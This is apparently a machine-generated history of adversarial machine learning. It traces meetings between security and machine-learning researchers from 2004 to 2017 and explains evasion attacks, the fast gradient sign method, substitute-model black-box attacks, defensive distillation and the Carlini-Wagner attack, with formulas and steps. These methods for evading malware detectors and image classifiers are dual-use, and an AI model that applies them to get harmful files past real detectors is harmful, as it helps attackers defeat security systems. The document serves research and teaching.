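# How computer security and machine learning researchers came together on adversarial robustness

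## The two research communities and the attack that brought them together

Adversarial robustness is the study of how machine learning models behave when someone chooses inputs, training data or queries to make them fail. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from data instead of hand-written rules. Examples include a spam filter trained on millions of sorted emails and a classifier that labels photographs. Two parts of computer science work on the subject. Computer security researchers study systems under attack, and machine learning researchers build the models and try to explain why they work. Rando and colleagues note in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) that the subject began with simple models that had well-defined objectives and later moved to large language models.

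### The attack and its vocabulary

Adversarial examples drew both groups in. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use the term for any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. They add that the literature has no consistent definition, and that many papers use the term only for a slightly altered version of an input that the model handled correctly. A photograph of a cat that a classifier labels "dog" after pixel changes too faint to see fits both definitions. A malicious program written from scratch to evade a learned virus detector fits only the broad one. Security researchers had an older name, "evasion attack", for fooling a trained model at the time of use.

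The significance of an attack depends on what the attacker could do. A threat model specifies this, along with what the attacker wants and knows. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is usually either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The attacker's goal alone changes the problem. Some attackers are content with any wrong label, while a malware author only wants a malicious program to be classified as harmless.

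The literature distinguishes two main cases by what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access sees the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. An attacker with black-box access can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), put a range of grey-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the model's architecture but not its parameters. The term "black-box" overstates the attacker's ignorance. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, point out that anyone attacking a malware detector at least knows its purpose and has to find out roughly what information it uses. For example, adding code that never runs does nothing against a detector that analyzes programs while they run.

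Researchers usually limit the attacker to a norm-bounded perturbation, meaning that the size of the change, under a chosen measure, must stay below a fixed number, often written ε. The most common measure for images is the largest change to any single pixel value. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1 lets the attacker move every value by at most eight steps. Carlini and colleagues concede that this limit matches real threats poorly, but they defend it as precise enough to measure. They also think a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions. Researchers later disputed how far real attackers face any such constraint.

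### A worked example

Even a linear classifier shows why tiny changes to an image can have large effects. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, gives the classifier 3,072 inputs, each between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and labels the image "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose some of the weights are 0.01 and the rest are -0.01.

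The attacker now raises each input that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers each input that has a negative weight by the same amount. One such change adds only about 0.0003 to the score. But all 3,072 changes raise the score, and the absolute weights sum to 30.72, so the changes together raise it by 8/255 × 30.72, or about 0.96. Any "dog" whose score was between −0.96 and 0 becomes a "cat". Reversing every change lowers the score by the same amount.

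The general rule follows in one line. If the attacker changes input *i* by ηᵢ, the score moves by

Σ wᵢηᵢ ≤ ε Σ |wᵢ|,

with equality when every ηᵢ equals ε times the sign of its weight. The largest possible shift is the limit times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument and drew the consequence: for a given average weight size, the shift grows with the number of inputs, although no single input ever moves by more than ε.

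If the changes are random instead, with a coin flip deciding whether each input goes up or down by 8/255, they mostly cancel. The expected shift is zero and its standard deviation is 8/255 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017, which is about 1/55 of the shift an attacker achieves with changes of the same size. Testing a model with random noise is therefore a poor way to measure how well it withstands a deliberate attack. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images, but 99% when they moved each pixel by up to a quarter of its range in the worst direction, which leaves the digits readable to a person.

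### Conferences as the units of a community

Those two error rates belong to the same model, and which one a researcher treats as important has a lot to do with where they publish. In computer science that means a conference, rather than a journal as in most sciences. Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist who disliked this system, wrote in Communications of the ACM in 2009 that the main role of conferences had become rating papers and people, and that hiring committees look first at a candidate's conference record. *Computer Science Should Stay Young*, a later defence of the conference system in the same magazine, agrees that refereed conferences are generally the most prestigious places to publish.

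Each conference has a programme committee of researchers who choose the papers, and Fortnow observed that members tend to favour work in their own areas. Their choices thus come close to defining what counts as good work in a field. Few people travel to a conference where they have no paper, so researchers in neighbouring fields may seldom meet.

Security has four main conferences: the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, the USENIX Security Symposium, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). Machine learning has three: NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). ICLR is the youngest. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded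 it in 2013 for deep learning, the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers. Computer vision has its own conferences, which cover similar subjects to the machine learning ones but sometimes follow different practices.

### What security researchers count as evidence

Security researchers assume the attacker knows a system's design. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, published in 1883, a system should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except a small secret such as a key. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning and set two conditions on the secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system.

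Security researchers expect attackers to adapt. Biggio and Roli illustrate this with spam. In 2005 spammers got round text filters by putting their message inside an image. Filter makers responded with software that read the text in the image, so the spammers added noise to the images to defeat it. Biggio and Roli conclude that designers should play the attacker and go through this cycle before releasing anything.

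Security researchers also judge systems by the worst case, because averages hide the failures an attacker looks for. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. An opponent who searches for it may find it at once. Vassilev and colleagues grant that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but justify them mainly as a way to test systems against worst-case adversaries.

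With that outlook, breaking something is a result in itself. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, took 16 review papers on AI security and privacy and sorted the works they cite into attacks and defences. Attacks outnumbered defences by 189 to 90 among the cited papers from security venues, and by 332 to 297 among those from AI venues. All four main security conferences leaned towards attacks, while NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each leaned slightly towards defences. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because the 16 reviews came from security and privacy venues and so cite AI papers chosen for a security audience. The direction is easier to believe, since a separate count found the same lean at security venues. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, found 21 attack papers and 4 defence papers on evasion at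 two of the security conferences in 2023.

Eykholt and colleagues argue that judging an isolated model against an all-knowing attacker is poor security practice, because engineers protect whole systems with several imperfect layers, and a layer that only slows an intruder down is still worth having. Security researchers can also be careless when they use machine learning as a tool. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp and colleagues listed ten common pitfalls in such work. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reproduces the list, which includes testing only in the laboratory and choosing an inappropriate threat model, both mistakes that an outsider would expect security researchers to avoid.

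### What machine learning researchers count as evidence

Benchmarks are central to machine learning. Researchers share a dataset, split it into training and test parts, and rank methods by their performance on the test part. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces the practice to the late 1980s, when David Aha, then a graduate student, assembled a repository of datasets that anyone could download. The test sets are public too, which statisticians would warn against. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes benchmarks as a mistake that worked even though it should not have.

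Several studies of the field's values fit this picture. Koch and Peterson, in *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, drew on interviews and archives covering 1956 to 2021 and concluded that AI became a field where progress means state-of-the-art accuracy, a better score than any earlier method. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, read 100 highly cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS and found that performance was the most common justification. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, ran word-based classifiers over 226,600 abstracts and found that computer vision papers stress performance, generalizability and novelty. But papers on operating systems and computer architecture also stress performance, so the emphasis is not unique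 to machine learning. Machine learning differs from security more in the kind of number its researchers try to improve, which is an average over a fixed set of examples.

Researchers can easily estimate such an average by taking the mean over a sample of a few hundred or a few thousand examples. Robustness is harder to measure because they must find the highest loss (a measure of the model's error) that any permitted change to each example could cause, then average those values. In symbols, the usual quantity is E[L(f(x), y)] and the robust one is E[max L(f(x′), y)], where the maximum is over every x′ within the limit ε of x. Carlini and colleagues note that computing this maximum exactly is usually impossible. Researchers approximate it by running attacks, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

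A fixed benchmark of attacks does not solve this, because people tuned its attacks against existing defences, and those attacks may well fail against a new defence for reasons unrelated to robustness. Many later defences passed such tests and then failed against attackers who had studied them.

There are exceptions here too. ICLR tells its 2026 reviewers that a paper can be valuable without state-of-the-art results, and NeurIPS tells reviewers of theory papers that a new algorithm need not outperform existing methods. Some machine learning researchers also criticise score-chasing. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites evidence that changing the test set or random seed can shift scores by more than a reported gain. Computer vision is an exception to the link between machine learning and defence papers. In Zhang's count, attacks outnumbered defences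 by more than four to one at the vision conference CVPR, and by even more at ICCV and ECCV.

### What convergence would look like

Two fields can study the same attack for years without learning much from each other, so convergence has to be judged by signs an outsider can check. There are four such signs: shared venues, authors, definitions and standards of evidence.

One way to measure how far the two fields have come together is to count shared venues and authors. Robustness papers could appear routinely at both USENIX Security and ICML, or the two fields could run a joint conference. The same people could publish in both fields, or security and machine learning researchers could write papers together. A few prolific authors can make such counts overstate how closely the fields are connected.

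Papers in this field define the same terms differently, so readers have to check each paper's definitions. In the late 2010s, Biggio and Roli used "targeted" for an attack on particular samples or a particular user, while Gilmer and colleagues used it for an attack that aims to produce a particular wrong label. Vassilev and colleagues set out in 2025 to supply a common language, but their glossary defines an adversarial example as a modified test sample, which is narrower than the definition Gilmer and colleagues adopted in 2018.

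If the two fields share standards of evidence, reviewers at ICLR and at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy will both demand evidence that someone who knows exactly how a new defence works has tried hard to break it. This is probably the most demanding of the four signs, because a paper can cross from one field to the other, with its authors and its vocabulary, even if its only proof is a benchmark score.

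## Small meetings between the two fields, 2004 to 2013

Spam was an early problem that the two fields shared. Researchers later disputed when the field began, but Biggio and Roli trace the first attacks to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes could get an email past a linear spam filter while leaving it readable. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the filter completely. Lowd and Meek called this assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* (2005) and studied an attacker who first has to reverse engineer the filter. Over the next eight years, people working on such problems organised a handful of small meetings, and many of the same names recur in the records.

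### A workshop at NIPS and a journal issue

Richard Lippmann of MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Pavel Laskov of the German research institute Fraunhofer FIRST and the University of Tübingen organised a workshop at NIPS in December 2007. Both applied machine learning to intrusion detection, the task of spotting attacks on computers and networks. In their announcement, *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security* (2007), they asked whether spam filters, virus detectors and other security applications shared problems, and whether machine learning could work at all against opponents who tamper with its training data. They also wanted to start a dialogue between security and machine learning researchers "already working on various security applications", and to interest the rest of NIPS in security. One of the workshop papers was *Learning To Predict Bad Behavior* (2008), by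 Ahmed Syed, Feamster and Gray.

A month later Laskov (2008) posted a call for papers to a machine learning mailing list, for a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* that he and Lippmann were to edit on the workshop's subject. They wanted to know how much effort an attacker needs to evade or subvert a learning algorithm, and how much accuracy a designer gives up for robustness. The call promised final decisions by August 2008, but the issue came out in 2010, with four papers. One classified the possible attacks on learning systems and reported tests of some of them on SpamBayes, a popular spam filter. Another presented classifiers that tolerate missing or corrupted inputs. The third dealt with malware that rewrites itself to escape detection, and the fourth with web pages built to trick search engines.

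Search-engine spam had its own workshop. *Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web (AIRWeb 2007)* (2007) lists organisers from Yahoo, Microsoft and Lehigh University. One of them, Carlos Castillo, also co-wrote the web spam paper in the journal issue. People who used machine learning against adversaries were thus spread across several meetings, each tied to an application.

### AISec at a security conference

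Security researchers got their own meeting on 27 October 2008, when CCS hosted the first Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence (AISec) in Alexandria, Virginia. Security researchers Dirk Balfanz and Jessica Staddon edited the proceedings. The workshop accepted seven research papers and two position papers.

dblp's *1st AISecCCS 2008* (2008) lists a broad programme, with papers on a generalised captcha (a test that tells people from programs), a system that learns its users' privacy preferences, a reputation system, a defence against flooding attacks on networks, malware, and worms. Christopher Clifton gave a keynote on private and secure machine learning, and Carl Landwehr gave one on AI and cyber security. Going by the titles, most of the papers used AI as a tool for security, and few were about attacks on the AI itself.

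One position paper did ask, and it came from a mixed group. The eight authors of *Open problems in the security of learning* (2008), by Barreno, Bartlett and colleagues, included the learning theorist Peter Bartlett and the security researcher Doug Tygar. They proposed three lines of research:

- proving bounds on how far an attacker can influence a learning system
- measuring what each kind of information or access is worth to the attacker
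- developing learning methods that hold up under attack

The first is a theorist's question and the second is close to what security researchers call a threat model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), expanded from an invited talk at AISec 2010, still described the subject as an emerging field. Four of its five authors had also written the 2008 position paper.

### Rieck's complaint about both communities

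Konrad Rieck, then at the Technical University of Berlin, thought both communities were at fault. In slides for a 2011 workshop, he drew threats, defence and learning twice, once for the security community and once for the learning community, under the heading "What's wrong?". He summed up the disagreement in two slogans, "This doesn't work!" and "That's already solved!"

In the accompanying paper, *Computer Security and Machine Learning* (2011), Rieck spelled out the complaint that many researchers had used security only to benchmark learning methods, with little interest in practical solutions. Security practitioners were sceptical of machine learning, and Rieck thought they had reasons to be. He wrote that a learning-based security system has to be effective and fast, make explainable decisions, allow an operator to correct it, and withstand attacks on itself. Most earlier research had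 considered only effectiveness and speed.

Resistance to attack was one of five requirements. Rieck pointed out that none of them was new to security, and that many conventional tools also failed to meet some of them. For example, an intrusion detector that doesn't use machine learning can still raise too many false alarms.

### Dagstuhl, September 2012

The most ambitious of these meetings took place at Dagstuhl, a German centre that hosts week-long seminars in computer science. Anthony Joseph and Doug Tygar of Berkeley, Laskov of Tübingen and Fabio Roli of Cagliari organised it, and Blaine Nelson of Tübingen coordinated it. Tygar's background was in security and Roli's was in pattern recognition, a field closely related to machine learning.

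Dagstuhl's page on the workshop (2012) lists 29 participants. Ten came from the organisers' three universities. Google, Microsoft, the music company SoundCloud and Germany's federal office for information security (BSI) sent one person each. Both organisers of the 2007 NIPS workshop attended, as did Lowd, Rieck and four of the eight people who wrote the 2008 position paper.

The programme had 22 invited talks, on subjects ranging from game theory and privacy-preserving learning to digital forensics, the detection of malicious advertisements and the use of machine learning in attacks (Joseph, Laskov and colleagues, 2013, in their report on the week, *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security*). Three working groups discussed learning as a security tool, the security of learning itself, and future applications.

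Participants repeatedly discussed the reluctance to use machine learning in security at all. They wanted methods whose decisions people could understand and trust, and they discussed how human operators could guide a learning system and catch its mistakes. After five years of meetings, the group had venues and authors in common but no shared standard of evidence. Participants agreed that the field needed a proper definition of security for learning algorithms and benchmarks to measure it.

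The organisers and Nelson also published a manifesto, in which Joseph and colleagues set out the open problems. Some were familiar security tasks, such as detecting attacks and analysing malicious software. Others concerned method, above all the development of formal approaches with provable security guarantees, on which little research existed. The manifesto also named areas outside traditional security where people might try to fool a learning system:

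- social media spam
- plagiarism detection and the identification of authors
- copyright enforcement
- computer vision, particularly for biometrics such as fingerprint or face recognition
- sentiment analysis, which judges whether a text is favourable or hostile

Computer vision was one item on a long list. Within a few years it would dominate the subject.

### The evasion attack of 2013

A year after the Dagstuhl workshop, six of its participants and two colleagues from Cagliari published a general method for fooling trained classifiers in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013). They presented it in Prague at ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference. Earlier evasion attacks had worked only on linear classifiers and a few related types, but this one worked on any classifier with a smooth enough score, including neural networks.

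The classifiers in question compute a score g(x) for each input x and call the input malicious if the score is zero or more. The attacker starts from a malicious input x⁰ and looks for a nearby input with the lowest possible score:

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d measures the size of the change and d_max is the limit on it. A change that only just crosses the boundary would also fool the classifier, but the defender could undo it by shifting the threshold slightly, so the attacker aims for a score well below zero. To find such an input, the attack uses gradient descent. It calculates which small change would lower the score fastest, makes that change, and repeats. Whenever a step goes past the limit, the attack moves the input back to the edge of the permitted region. It stops when further steps no longer help.

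Gradient descent can go wrong here. It may end up in a region where the classifier saw no training data, and there the score may be flat or arbitrary. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term, which pulls the attack towards known benign samples. The attacker now minimises

g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h),

where x₁ to xₙ are the benign samples and k is largest when x is close to xᵢ. The number h sets how quickly the pull fades with distance, and λ sets how much it counts. With λ at zero the attack is plain gradient descent. They called the extra term "mimicry", after a trick for disguising malicious network traffic as normal traffic.

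They first tried the attack on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Without mimicry, the altered 3 fooled the classifier but barely resembled a 7, while with mimicry it looked like a mixture of the two digits.

The main test was on malicious PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's internal structure. Removing an object from a PDF tends to break it, while adding one is easy, so the attacker could only increase the counts. The data consisted of 500 malicious and 500 benign files, and each detector's threshold allowed it to flag 0.5% of benign files by mistake.

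Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time. The attack mostly added the same keyword repeatedly until that keyword reached its maximum count, then moved on to the next most useful one. Because the limit applied to the total number of additions, the attacker did best by adding the keywords with the most weight. In the image example of the previous section, the best attack changes every pixel a little because the limit applies to each pixel separately.

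Neural networks seemed much harder to fool, partly because their scores were almost flat for many malicious files, which left gradient descent with no direction to follow. Adding the mimicry term gave the attack a direction, and it then succeeded far more often. Researchers later called it gradient masking when a model resists gradient-based attacks without being more robust.

Biggio and colleagues also simulated an attacker who could not see inside the detector and had only 100 sample files, but could obtain the detector's labels for them. This attacker trained a substitute detector on those labels and made files to evade the substitute. Without mimicry, these files got past the real detector only slightly less often than files made with full knowledge of it.

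The method is limited to cases where the attacker can turn the altered keyword counts back into a working file. Biggio and colleagues considered this straightforward for their PDF detector but difficult for detectors with more complicated features. They suggested adding attack samples to the training data as a possible defence, but warned that better security would probably mean more false alarms. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits the paper with the first evidence that non-linear malware detectors are vulnerable to such attacks, contrary to an earlier report. It also lists later attacks that use the same kind of optimisation against PDF detectors, programs and image classifiers.

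### Why the community stayed small

Machine learning conferences were open to this work, so most researchers must have stayed away for reasons other than exclusion. The evasion paper appeared at ECML PKDD, and ICML had accepted a paper by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov on attacking training data in 2012. ICML gave that paper its Test of Time award ten years later, as Biggio (2025) recalled in a keynote.

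Interest may have been limited because there were few learned systems to attack. Rieck's slides mention a large body of research and almost no practical products. According to *SoK: Applying Machine Learning in Security* (2016), large-scale applications got little attention for years because computing resources were limited. But spam filters were in wide use and under constant attack. *Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2006), the introduction to an earlier journal collection, describes a method that often halved the amount of image spam a filter missed. Commercial filter companies had apparently adopted it. A shortage of targets explains the limited interest in attacking intrusion detectors better than it explains the limited interest in the subject as a whole.

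Data was another obstacle. Companies are reluctant to share records of attacks on their networks, and *Ten AI Stepping Stones for Cybersecurity* (2019) discusses how privacy concerns restrict what they can collect and share. Labels were scarce too. At NIPS in 2007, the organisers of a separate workshop on computer systems warned machine learning researchers that labels could be hard to get and success hard to define. Researchers could still do a good deal with public data. The 2013 experiments used malicious files from a public collection and benign files from the web.

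The lack of a shared benchmark is the most convincing explanation for the machine learning side, where researchers compare methods by their scores on common test sets. Security did have public datasets, including a 1998 network intrusion evaluation by the US defence research agency DARPA and a 1999 data mining contest. Researchers could use these to rank detectors on recorded attacks, but not to measure how well a detector would work against someone trying to evade it. In 2012, the Dagstuhl participants were still asking for a benchmark that measured this. CPS-VO's *Panel: Machine Learning and Security*, an undated panel announcement, makes the same complaint and adds that evaluations used off-the-shelf malware that did not adapt.

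On the security side, distrust of machine learning probably mattered more. A security researcher who expected learned detectors to fail in practice had little reason to spend a year finding new ways to break them. The organisers of a robotics workshop at NIPS in 2007 described a similar distrust in their field, writing that many roboticists still dismissed machine learning as inapplicable or inferior to hand-crafted methods.

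## Deep learning researchers find the attack and security researchers take it up, 2013 to 2017

A few months after Biggio and colleagues presented their attack on PDF detectors, a group of deep learning researchers arrived at a similar method. According to Biggio and Roli, the group wanted to see what deep networks had learned about objects, so they searched for the smallest changes to an image that would alter its label. The changes they found were almost invisible, although they had expected the search to reshape the object or its background.

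### A puzzle about neural networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported this as one of two counter-intuitive properties of neural networks. The other was that a single unit carries no clearer meaning than a random mixture of units. The seven researchers worked at Google, Facebook, New York University and the University of Montreal. They did not discuss who might want to fool a network or what an attacker would know, and none of their 13 references is a security paper.

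Their search starts from an image x and a wrong label l, and looks for a small change r that makes the network answer l. They minimised

c·|r| + loss(x + r, l),

keeping every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1. The loss is low when the network is confident in l, and the constant c sets how much a larger change costs. They used a standard optimisation routine called L-BFGS and repeated the search with different values of c to keep the change small.

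The search succeeded for every image they tried, on every network. On AlexNet, a well-known network for recognising objects in photographs, the average distortion was about 0.0065, or less than two of the 255 steps in a pixel's range. Random noise did far less damage. A digit classifier still got 51% of its images right when the noise was so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that an image altered to fool one network often fooled another, a property now known as transfer. They trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Images altered to fool the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time. When they enlarged the changes, the rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

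They had no firm explanation for any of this. They suggested that adversarial examples might lie among ordinary images as the rational numbers lie among the reals, so rare that a test set never contains one, yet close to every image.

### The linear explanation and a fast attack

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. If so, tiny changes to an input would add up in a deep network as they do in a linear classifier. Designers do favour nearly linear networks because they are easier to train.

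If this is right, an attacker can treat a deep network as if it were linear and fool it in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the loss that training reduces, θ represents the network's parameters and y is the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows which direction to move each pixel to raise the loss, and how steeply the loss rises. The attack ignores the steepness and moves every pixel by ε in that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one backward pass through the network, a routine step in training, while L-BFGS needs many.

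With ε at 0.25, a shallow classifier misread 99.9% of the attacked MNIST digits, and a deeper "maxout" network misread 89.4%. With ε at 0.1, a similar network misclassified 87.15% of attacked images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Both networks gave their wrong answers with an average confidence of about 97%. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that people can still read the digits because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. For large photographs, they showed a single example with an invisible change. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites later tests in which the method produced error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

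Because the attack took so little computation, Goodfellow and colleagues could run it at every step of training and teach the network on a mixture of clean and attacked images, a method called adversarial training. It cut the maxout network's error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. They were at least as interested in its effect on accuracy on clean images. A larger network trained this way averaged 0.782% error on clean digits, which they reported as the best result on that version of the benchmark, though it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier 0.79%. Like the 2013 paper, theirs cites no security research.

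The attack has held up better than the explanation for it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation on networks made of many exactly linear pieces. If the explanation held exactly, an image and its attacked version would lie on the same piece. The paper found them on different pieces, and found that the networks were less linear in the attack's direction than in a random one. According to *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), later work also contradicted the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets, showing that they fill dense regions. The 2021 paper also describes a newer theory, that networks rely on features that predict the label well but that small changes can easily disturb.

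### Security researchers describe the attacker

Security researchers began with the question that both deep learning papers had left out. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, wrote out a threat model for attacks on deep networks. The paper appeared in 2016 at the IEEE's European security conference, and its authors came from three American universities and the US Army Research Laboratory. They listed four goals, from merely lowering a network's confidence to making a particular input come out as a particular label. They also distinguished five attackers, roughly from strongest to weakest, by what each one has:

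- the training data and the complete network
- the complete network, including its parameters, but not the training data
- a dataset similar to the training data
- an "oracle", meaning the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs
- a collection of inputs and outputs, with no ability to choose the inputs

They compared the oracle to a chosen-plaintext attack in cryptography, where a codebreaker picks messages and sees them encrypted. They compared the last case to a known-plaintext attack. In this scheme, the attack discovered in 2013 became one of several kinds, with a goal and a required level of access.

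Their own attack assumed the second attacker. It calculates how each pixel affects the score of every label, ranks the pixels in a "saliency map", and changes a few of the most useful ones by a large amount, whereas the fast gradient sign method changes every pixel slightly. The attack made the classifier label digits as a chosen wrong digit 97.10% of the time while altering 4.02% of the pixels on average.

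### Attacking a model through a copy

The oracle attacker was the more realistic one, because companies were starting to sell access to models without revealing their parameters. Goodfellow joined the security group for this work. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, cited earlier research from both communities and used transfer, which Szegedy's group had reported as a curiosity, as a method of attack:

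1. The attacker collects a small set of inputs, such as ten images of each digit, and asks the target model to label them.
2. The attacker trains a network of their own, the substitute, on those labels.
3. For each input, the attacker makes a new one by moving a short distance in the direction that most affects the substitute's score for that label. The target labels the new inputs too, and the attacker retrains the substitute.
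4. After several rounds, the attacker runs a white-box attack on the substitute and submits the resulting adversarial examples to the target.

Step 3 saves queries by concentrating them where the label is likely to change. When Papernot and colleagues queried random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn.

They tried the attack on MetaMind, an online service that trained networks for its customers. Starting from 150 test digits, they got the service's model to misclassify 84.24% of their adversarial examples. They also trained a substitute starting from 100 digits they had drawn by hand on a laptop's trackpad. It recognised only 67% of ordinary digits, but MetaMind's model still misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it. Against models hosted by Amazon and Google, 800 queries led to misclassification rates of 96.19% and 88.94%. *Transferability in Machine Learning*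 (2016) extended the method to pairs of different types of model, including support vector machines and decision trees.

These results showed that hiding a model's parameters offers little protection, but Papernot and colleagues had not broken a product in use. They had created all three target models themselves by uploading MNIST to the services. Amazon's was a simple logistic regression, a type already known to be easy to fool. The changes to the images were also large, up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

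### Defensive distillation

Members of the same group also proposed the best-known early defence. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) adapted a technique for training a small network to imitate a large one. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2016.

The defence works on the last layer of a classifier, which turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit for label i, its probability is

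Fᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

The number T, the temperature, is normally 1. Raising it pushes the probabilities closer together. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record the probabilities it gives each label.
3. Train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, using those probabilities in place of the labels.
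4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network to use.

Papernot and colleagues reasoned that the probabilities carry extra information. A badly written 7 might come out as 60% "7" and 40% "1", and training the second network on such probabilities makes it less likely to become overconfident. They expected this to make the network smoother, with smaller gradients for an attacker to follow. At a temperature of 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of 10,000 test photographs, compared with only 8 photographs for an ordinary network.

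They then ran their saliency-map attack on 100 images from each dataset, trying all nine wrong labels for each image and changing at most 112 input values. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

The argument had a gap at step 4. Papernot and colleagues derived that a high temperature shrinks the gradients if the logits stay the same. They offered only an intuition that the benefit would survive when the temperature returned to 1, and said this needed more formal analysis.

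### How Carlini and Wagner broke it

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that a network trained at a temperature of 100 learns to make its logits about 100 times larger, which cancels the division by the temperature. They found that the total size of the logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

Suppose a network with two labels is trained at a temperature of 100 and gives the less likely label a probability of 0.7%. This takes a gap of 500 between the logits, compared with 5 at a temperature of 1. If the temperature then returns to 1 and the gap stays at 500, the probability falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷. Neural networks usually run on 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent anything so small, so the probability and its gradient both round to zero. Attacks that relied on this gradient then had no direction to follow,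 but the network was still easy to fool, and the logits still contained the information an attacker needed.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, made the saliency-map attack work again with two small changes. They divided the logits by the temperature before calculating gradients and simplified how the attack chose pixels. The modified attack succeeded more often on the distilled network than on an ordinary one. In the same month, July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

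Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, followed in August with a much stronger attack, which they presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2017. In its main version, the attacker looks for a change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ),

where every pixel value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1, and

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

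The terms work as follows:

- ‖δ‖² is the squared length of the change, which keeps the altered image close to the original.
- Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for label i, and t is the label the attacker wants. As long as another label leads, f equals the size of its lead, so reducing f brings the target label closer to winning.
- κ sets how far the target label has to lead before f stops falling. At zero, the attack is content with a bare win.
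- c balances the two aims. The attack tries different values and settles on the smallest one that succeeds.

Carlini and Wagner kept the pixel values valid by writing the altered image x + δ as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, any w gives pixel values between 0 and 1.

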